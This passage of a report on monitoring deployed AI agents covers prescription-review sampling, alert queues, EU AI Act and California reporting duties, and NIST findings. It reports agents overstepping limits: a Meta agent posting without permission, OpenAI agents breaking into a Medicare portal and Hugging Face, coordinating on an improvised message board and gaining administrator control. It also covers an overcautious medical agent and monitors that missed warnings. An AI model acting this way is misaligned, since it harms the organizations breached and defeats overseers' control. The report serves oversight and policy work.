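If the same thing happens every month, the chance that the review has found at least one faulty prescription doesn't pass 50% until the fourth month, when eight patients have already received a faulty prescription. These figures hold only if the physician recognizes every faulty prescription in the sample, and a tired or hurried physician will miss some.

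Random samples work much better for common mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain about five of them and would almost always contain at least one. Monthly spot checks can therefore show that an agent has become worse overall, perhaps after a change of model, but they will often miss rare, serious errors.

Physicians can find more faulty renewals by concentrating on the riskiest cases. If 100 of Doctronic's 1,000 monthly renewals were for blood thinners and both faulty ones were among them, physicians would find both by reading those 100, with no extra work. As in Pinterest's sampling, the other 900 should still have some chance of selection. Escalations by pharmacists and complaints from patients can also reveal errors outside the sample, although patients may not recognize a mistake.

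### Loosening a cautious system

Doctronic's physicians judged almost a third of its agent's clinical escalations to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But in a data sheet that TechTarget quotes, the state office describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

There is a good case for reducing physician review, because every needless escalation takes a physician's time and may delay a medicine the patient needs. The office's memo cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. An agent that escalated every patient would catch every case that needed a physician, but it would be useless because physicians would still have to review everyone.

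However, changing a general threshold to cut needless escalations usually cuts some appropriate ones too. Suppose the company halves the 87 needless escalations per 1,000 requests, and the change also removes one in ten of the 193 appropriate ones. Physicians would receive about 43 fewer needless cases, but the agent would miss 19 more patients who needed a physician. Misses would rise from 65 to 84 by the first reviewer's standard, or from 22 to 41 if only the objections upheld by a second physician count.

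The finding that the agent is overcautious is also less certain than the finding that physicians agree with its renewals. The published accounts mention a second opinion only when the first physician objected to a renewal. If a second physician also reviewed the 87 "overly cautious" escalations and sided with the agent in two-thirds of them, as happened with the disputed renewals, only 29 would still count as overly cautious. The agent's escalations would then be 90% appropriate, and there would be much less to gain from loosening it. Doctronic also charges patients for renewals ($4 at launch), so its physicians should not be the only judges of whether the agent should approve more.

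Changing one specific rule is safer than loosening the rules generally. If the agent escalates everyone on a certain allergy drug because they haven't had a blood test that no guideline recommends, the company can remove only that requirement. It can then run the old and new versions of the agent on the same stored cases and have physicians who don't work for the company review every case that changes from escalation to renewal.

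To establish with 95% confidence that the new version loses fewer than 1% of appropriate escalations, the company would need about 300 appropriate escalations with none lost. At the rate of the first five months, that would take more than 1,500 requests, which is probably several times as many as phase one will supply. Until it has that evidence, the state could keep physicians reviewing the affected renewals before they reach the pharmacy, even if the rest of the agent's work moves to phase two.

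## Incidents noticed late, and the people who read the alerts

In the later phases of Utah's pilots, a physician may not read a prescription until after the patient has collected it, so the harm from a mistake depends partly on how soon someone finds the mistake. In three 2026 incidents involving other agents, the delays ranged from about two hours to almost three months. Better monitoring speeds up discovery but not containment or notification, so it helps to consider the three separately.

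| Time since the agent's action | Meta, March | Medicare portal, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator discovers it | within about 2 hours | 54 days | 9 days |
| Someone contains it | about 2 hours | 88 days | 2 days, by the target |
| The operator informs those affected | unclear | 83 days | 9 days |

### Two hours of exposure at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. The employee followed its advice, which gave engineers access to large amounts of company and user data they were not authorized to see. The exposure lasted two hours according to The Guardian (2026), more than two according to ITPro, and nearly two according to AI Incident Database's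 *Incident 1471*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

The agent had given its advice in writing, so Meta had at least that record. It is unclear from the coverage whether an alert fired, who first noticed the exposure, or whether Meta informed the affected users. A security review followed, but the coverage doesn't include its findings.

Meta told The Guardian that "No user data was mishandled" and that a human could also have given bad advice. The agent only posted a message, and an employee acting on its advice made the change that exposed the data. A guardrail on the agent's tool calls could have held the post for approval, but it would not have inspected the employee's change. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the breach to AI systems acting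 without authorization. A company that relied on this description might restrict its agents but fail to check changes that employees make on an agent's advice.

### Eighty-three days before a warning

In June, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending in an internal test, and the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarizes documents tabled in Australia's parliament, which place the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

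OpenAI had kept data from the agent's run, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had logs that it later compared with OpenAI's account. The portal had also refused some of the agent's requests, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These refusals were trigger events, but there is no sign that they led anyone to investigate. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency.

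OpenAI found the breach while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first read it about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

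The weakness therefore remained for 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Immediate detection would have removed 54 of those days. OpenAI's delay in reporting accounts for another 29, and the agency's handling of the email for the last five. OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

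Kwon told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. The company was also monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That was much faster than the 83 days in June, but a single case can't establish how reliable the new procedure is. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

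The Australian government asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected site and ordered a rapid review. It later accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including those for a new regulator and deadlines for reporting incidents.

### An alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws, and they expected Hugging Face to hold material that would help them. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. General security monitoring was still running, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several signals.

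| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response are still unaware of the board's importance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call staff link it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an overloaded internal service | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control, shut the service down and make repairs; tests resume on 7 July |
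| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent has attacked it | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate and stop the test |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

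The alert on 27 June correctly detected a problem two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and it would count as a success in a calculation of the monitoring tool's sensitivity. The staff who investigated it found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but this information did not reach the leaders who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

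Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its own systems. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a second-hand account by the blogger Dubach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These events did not identify the operator. The companies made the connection to OpenAI by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

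Chance also helped OpenAI discover its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had not contributed to the attack. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have found out later.

On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that examine a model's written reasoning and its actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

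OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. The monitor's value also depends on its false-alarm rate, since staff who receive many pages about harmless tests may dismiss a serious one too quickly.

### What an overseer has to notice

The staff on call on 27 June traced the alert to the right test but misjudged the danger. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines why even experts find agents difficult to oversee. Passi and Singh did some of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. Because the study is qualitative,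 it can explain how oversight fails but cannot show how often.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the agent's limits, can observe its actions and have real control over it. They examine three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it beforehand.

In an audit at the laboratory, the team found that an agent had reached an acceptable answer by the wrong method. The agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The scientists average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. If three flies moved at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second, for example, using only the middle one would give the correct average of 10. The agent's chosen fly also happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the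 automatic test. An audit limited to failed runs would have missed the shortcut, which the team found only by examining the agent's steps.

Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain its steps afterwards would be quicker, but the explanation can be incomplete or wrong.

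Live monitoring adds time pressure. In another task, an agent had to label video frames by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a graph of the two front legs, whose movements should alternate when a fly walks. But some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that confuses them attaches every label to the wrong frame, and the graph can still look right. Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few cues chosen for the task instead of everything the agent does. This suits known dangers, but an unexpected error may leave all of those cues looking normal.

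Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The laboratory's scientists debated how much of the method to include in the prompt. The agent might choose a bad method with too little guidance, but if the scientists gave too much, they would be doing part of the work themselves and would learn less about the agent from the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt than with the short one, but it also used more tokens and so cost more.

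Passi and Singh conclude that organizations should decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a new run, and should give those people enough time and training. Otherwise, an overseer may take the blame for a failure that the system's design made hard to notice.

### Tired analysts and clinicians who learned to respond

Security analysts have worked with automatic alerts for decades. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Tech Policy Press) that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. The burnout figure appears to come from a 2022 survey by Tines, a company that sells software for automating security work. In that survey, 71% of 468 American analysts reported some level of burnout.

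The survey is weak evidence that overload makes analysts miss attacks. The analysts assessed their own condition, burnout can also result from night shifts or poor management, and Tines has a commercial interest because it sells a remedy for heavy workloads. The planted-command experiment with Claude Code is more direct evidence of fatigue, because the testers' refusal rate fell as a session went on.

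A study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, offers evidence that training and design can improve people's response to alerts. An AI tool checked clinicians, the reverse of the arrangement in Utah. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool ran automatically at key points in a visit and showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, or red for a possible serious error, which the clinician had to look at before continuing. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

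Displaying the alerts was not enough alone. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with the tool's last verdict still red, both among clinicians who could see it and in the comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and gave them feedback on how they handled alerts. The share of visits that ended in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed near 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they had learned from earlier ones.

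The design also mattered. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, so it could not help a clinician who was wrong but felt sure enough not to ask. The newer version interrupted clinicians only for the most serious concerns.

A lower share of visits ending in red doesn't by itself prove that care improved, because clinicians might have followed bad advice or reworded their notes to satisfy the tool. The physicians' ratings make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they had recovered, and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study. The clinicians were also treating the patients themselves, while a reviewer with a long queue of another system's alarms has less context and may respond differently.

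### Five hundred hours of alarms

In the first section's worked example, the shop's guardrail raised about 5,090 alarms per million actions. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 509 hours. Only 90 of the alarms are for bad actions, so reviewers would spend more than five and a half hours for each bad action they confirm.

Suppose the million actions take place in a 30-day month and each employee can review alarms for 120 hours a month. The shop then needs between four and five reviewers. If it wants someone on duty at all times, it has to cover 720 hours, which takes six people. Even then, alarms will sometimes arrive while the reviewer is busy. If they arrive at random and at a steady average rate, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

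average wait = review time × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that every review takes the same time.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a month | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,090 | 71% | 7 minutes |
| 0.6% | 6,090 | 85% | 16 minutes |
| 0.7% | 7,090 | 98% | over 3 hours |

A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.7% increases the workload by 39% but makes the average wait more than 25 times as long. Above 7,200 alarms a month, the queue keeps growing until the reviewer starts to rush or skip cases. A manager who plans staffing by total hours alone could easily miss these delays. In practice, alarms tend to arrive in bursts, for instance after a faulty update, so actual waits would often be longer.

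### Triage, random audits and automatic stops

Triage by severity lets reviewers read the most dangerous alarms first. Suppose a severity rule selects 500 of the shop's alarms, and these include 80 of the 90 bad actions. Reading them takes 50 hours. The shop could then read a random tenth of the other 4,590 alarms, which takes another 46 hours and finds, on average, one of the ten remaining bad actions. The shop would find about 81 of the 90 bad actions in 96 hours, compared with the 509 hours needed to read every alarm.

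The random part tests the severity rule. If reviewers found ten bad actions among the sampled low-priority alarms instead of one, they would know that the rule was missing about 100 bad actions. The shop would still need a separate sample of actions that raised no alarm. Such audits measure and correct a system over time, but they are too slow and cover too few actions to prevent a particular harmful action.

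Triage also depends on what "severe" means. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach low in impact because it found no sign that the agent had accessed personal data. That was a reasonable rating of the damage, but the agent had broken into a government system on its own initiative, which was also a warning about what such agents might do elsewhere. A separate rating for the agent's behaviour could have brought the case to senior officials sooner.

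Automatic stops don't have to wait for a reviewer, but imprecise alarms make many of them needless. If the shop halted its agent at every alarm, about 5,000 of the 5,090 stops would be needless. Blocking only the suspicious refund would do less damage, and the shop could reserve full stops for signs that the agent was evading its limits. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a compromise that gives staff a short time to clear a severe alert before the pause. The rule requires a separate queue for severe alerts, because in a shared queue with an average wait of three hours, most would pass the deadline before anyone read them.

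A stop also has to reach every copy of the agent. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but staff found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now working on tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page.

### What monitoring costs

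Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, retrieve their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would create an impractical amount of data, and parts of it may be held by different companies that don't share them. Checking the activity in real time takes additional computing power, and a person still has to decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory. Making that judgment requires knowledge of banking and practice in sorting alerts.

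Some of these costs can fall sharply. Srikumar and Nguyen report that one set of Anthropic's real-time classifiers initially added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% with a two-stage design like that of DoorDash's grounding check. Both designs have the same limit on what they can catch.

The two authors recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely and keeping less detail about the rest. They point to network security, where some systems record only one in every 1,000 packets. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but poorly for preserving evidence of rare events. If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the operator randomly keeps one action in 1,000, the log has about a 1% chance of containing any of the ten. The bank could therefore sample routine reads but keep a full record of payments, deletions, permission changes and contact with outside systems.

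Some critics would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures their designers predicted. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument, since the agents escaped a restricted environment. But monitoring had detected trouble two weeks earlier and did not prevent the attack, so the bank would need both restrictions and monitoring, and someone with the authority to act on an alert.

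Stored records can be useful long after an agent has finished. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old runs, which it could not have done if it had kept only a small sample. OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors to review around 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day. At the same rate, a company with a thousandth as much data would pay about $500 a day.

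## Legal duties to log, monitor and report, and NIST's findings on practice

OpenAI decided how long to keep the records in which it found the Medicare breach, and when to tell Services Australia. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. Companies will have to keep logs, monitor these systems and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, although most of these duties don't start until December 2027. California has a simpler requirement for companies that run companion chatbots, which must produce an annual count of one kind of trigger event.

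### From a log entry to a regulator

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its field of use, not on how many alarms it raises. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers fields such as recruitment, education and creditworthiness, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. Most coding agents and delivery-support chatbots probably fall outside both annexes.

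Six articles of the AI Act link an event inside the system to a regulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this year's changes marked.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it |
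| 19 and 26 | Both | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation; if its use may pose a risk, inform the provider and the authority and suspend use |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

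A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of people's rights. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

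Trigger events are not on this list. If a guardrail stops every bad action before it does harm, the provider has no serious incident to report, however often the guardrail fires.

### A loan agent whose alarms rise

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys an agent that a software company launched in January 2028. The agent reads 10,000 loan applications a month and recommends approval or refusal. A guardrail compares the income the agent used with the applicant's payslip and sends any mismatch to a loan officer. The guardrail normally raises about 120 alarms a month, a number that varies by chance by about 11 either way, but in April it raises 310.

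| Date in 2028 | Event | Article |
|---|---|---|
| From January | The system logs each application, recommendation and alarm, and both companies keep the logs they control | 12, 19, 26 |
| 2 May | The officer who oversees the agent notices April's total and starts reading a sample of 50 alarms | 14, 26 |
| 4 May | In 30 of the 50, the agent counted maternity pay as no income; the bank suspends it and informs the provider and the authority | 26 |
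| 9 May | The bank searches older logs, finds 40 women whom it wrongly refused, and tells the provider at once | 26 |
| 12 May | The provider traces the fault to an update in March and reports it | 72, 73 |
| 19 May | The authority's seven days for taking appropriate measures end | 73 |

The 40 women had sent benefit letters instead of payslips, so the guardrail had nothing to compare and raised no alarm. The rise in alarms led the bank to these cases, but the rise alone did not require a report. The Act sets no alarm rate at which a deployer must act, and the same rise could have come from a new payslip format that the guardrail misread.

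The refusals are probably a serious incident, since EU law forbids treating women less favourably because of maternity when they seek services. If the agent had misread incomes at random and refused just as many people, the refusals might not have counted as a serious incident, because none of the other categories fits well. If the same fault had affected applicants in several countries, it could have counted as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days.

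The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. Keeping a copy of the faulty version would therefore be sensible.

Some details depend on the companies involved. A bank can meet its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records. If the software company had also developed the underlying model, it would report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduces this change and allows the AI Office to order such companies to preserve data.

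That power could matter because an error may be discovered more than six months after it begins. If the fault had begun in January and the bank had noticed it in September, a company could already have deleted the earliest logs unless another law required it to keep them. OpenAI's review of its old tests goes back to November 2025, further than six months of logs would have allowed.

### Start dates, guidance and standards

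The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the fields in Annex III, which include lending, and until 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. They are in another chapter, and the Omnibus does not postpone them. The general start date remains 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, therefore treats both articles as already applicable to high-risk products under part of Annex I. However, both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which suggests that lawmakers expected most providers to need them from December 2027.

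The duties apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the software company had launched the loan agent in November 2027 and not changed its design, the bank would have had no duty under Article 26 to suspend it.

Companies are preparing with little official help. In September 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for applying Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final version was due in August 2025, but the Commission had still not published it a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By then only five countries had given the Commission a contact point without conditions, so a provider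 elsewhere might not know where to send a report.

A company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm bulletin dated 2 December, reports that the Commission has recognized the first one, EN 18286. It covers quality management, so no logging standard had this status before it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, but it would need the same recognition to create this presumption. Until a logging standard is recognized, providers must work out for themselves which events to record. The 12 fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose would be a reasonable start.

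Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models are already subject to separate incident duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243, a 2025 California law, covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. It requires operators to have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). Each referral is a trigger event, even though these chatbots mostly talk and don't act.

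The enacted text, LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Each report must give the number of referral notifications the operator issued "in the preceding calendar year", so the first reports should cover 2026. Reports must also describe the operator's protocols and must not contain personal information about users.

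The number of referrals depends on how many users are in distress, how well the detector recognizes them and when the operator chooses to show a notification. The table applies the alarm-rate formula from the first section to four invented operators, each with a million conversations a year.

| Operator (invented) | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Reported referrals | Missed conversations |
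|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 90% | 0.02% | about 2,000 | 200 |
| B | 2,000 | 40% | 0.02% | about 1,000 | 1,200 |
| C | 1,000 | 90% | 0.01% | about 1,000 | 100 |
| D | 1,000 | 40% | 0.16% | about 2,000 | 600 |

B and C report the same number of referrals, but B misses twelve times as many conversations as C. A and D also report the same number, although most of D's referrals go to people who expressed no suicidal thoughts. An office that ranked the operators by referrals could not tell from that ranking which detector works.

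Real reports will be even harder to compare. The law does not require operators to report the number of users or conversations, so a large service may report more referrals because of its size. Operators also count notifications rather than people, so one that repeats the hotline number after every worrying message will report more than one that shows it once per conversation. Some users may also learn to avoid words that trigger the notification, which would lower the count even if those users were in no less danger.

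According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report the number of times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and the number of times the chatbot itself raised the subject. The second count would have measured the chatbot's conduct more directly. That version also required regular independent audits, which could have tested the detector. In the final reporting duty, lawmakers kept only the count of referrals and the description of protocols.

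### What practitioners told NIST

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The resulting categories fit the loan agent as follows.

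| Type of monitoring | NIST's question | Possible measure for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of incomes it reads correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed lookups of credit records |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often officers correct a wrong recommendation |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Instructions that outsiders hide in uploaded documents |
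| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Refusal rates for women and men with similar finances |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Groups that lose access to credit across many banks |

The report collects opinions, so it can show which problems practitioners recognize but not how often each occurs. The workshops also predate the 2026 agent incidents. Even so, several of the problems would make duties under EU law hard to carry out.

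Drift is a gradual change in the data an agent receives or in its performance. Workshop participants wanted an agreed baseline and a threshold for action. The Act requires the bank to monitor the agent but sets neither. If the bank compared each month only with the previous one, a steady rise of five alarms a month would look like chance, even though the monthly total would rise from 120 to 180 in a year. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline would reveal the change.

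The correct answers against which outputs could be compared are often late or missing, as Rao and colleagues also note. A bank may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Someone has to reread the applications to find wrongful refusals.

Logs scattered across systems are another barrier. The bank holds the application, the software company may hold the agent's tool calls, a model supplier may hold the model's output, and a credit bureau holds its own record of the lookup. The Act's six-month rule applies only to logs under the provider's or deployer's control. Article 12 also doesn't require a shared case number, so staff could have all four records and still be unable to match them.

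The Act also relies on people being able to oversee the agent effectively, but practitioners struggle to expand human review as fast as their systems grow. At ten minutes each, the bank's 310 alarms take 52 hours to read. Rereading all 10,000 applications would take almost 1,700 hours, which would require about 14 full-time reviewers if each reads for 120 hours a month. An LLM judge could screen every application, but staff would still have to check some of its verdicts. NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

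Participants were also unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use once it has reason to suspect a risk, but does not specify how long the bank may investigate a suspicious number before that number counts as such a reason. A bank could set rules in advance, for instance that twice the normal number of alarms starts a review within two days, and that a confirmed pattern of wrong refusals stops the agent.

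### Compulsory reports and the incentive to detect less

The Commission's draft guidance gives four purposes for incident reports, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* summarizes as early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust. The case for early warning is strongest when many companies use the same agent. Suppose a fault causes one wrongful refusal in 20,000 applications. A bank with 10,000 applications a month would see one case every two months and might dismiss it as a clerical error. Forty such banks would together see 20 cases a month, enough for a regulator to recognize a pattern if the banks reported them.

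Voluntary reports are unlikely to provide this. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and a company that reports alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. Requiring every company to report reduces that disadvantage. Article 73 would help only partly in this example, because each bank would first have to recognize its single case as a serious incident.

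Critics object to the cost. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims expects SB 243 to require logs from which companies can count referrals accurately, and perhaps new contracts with chatbot suppliers. EU lawmakers justified the Omnibus partly by saying that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected, which they blamed on late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Counting the entries in an existing log costs little, but interpreting the count requires human judgments, which cost far more.

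Privacy is a harder objection, because the most useful records are often the most sensitive. The loan agent's logs contain salaries and family circumstances, and a companion chatbot's may contain a user's thoughts of suicide. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details in an incident report could help outsiders identify a user even without a name. California avoids much of this danger by asking for totals, but the state then cannot tell whether 1,000 referrals went to 1,000 people or to 100 people ten times each. An operator could count the distinct users itself and report only that total, which would show how many people were referred without identifying them.

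A reported count can also reward poor detection. Workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. Operator A in the table could become operator B by making its detector less sensitive. Its reported referrals would halve, which would look like an improvement, but missed conversations would rise from 200 to 1,200. An operator that wanted to appear caring could instead show the hotline number to almost everyone, until users stopped noticing it.

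Article 73 creates a similar incentive because its deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that never examines its agent's refusals may never become aware of one. Articles 26 and 72 counter this by requiring companies to look for problems. An authority enforcing them has to check how a company monitors its agent as well as what it reports.

Regulators could reduce the incentive by requiring a test of the detector along with the count. An auditor might send each chatbot 200 scripted conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Operator A would detect about 180 and operator B about 80, a difference far too large to be due to chance, and making the detector less sensitive would lower an operator's score. The scripts would have to change each year and resemble real conversations, or operators could tune their detectors to the test. Checking a random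 sample of conversations without referrals would add evidence from real users, though someone would have to read private messages. Doctronic's monthly reports to Utah include a similar random sample.
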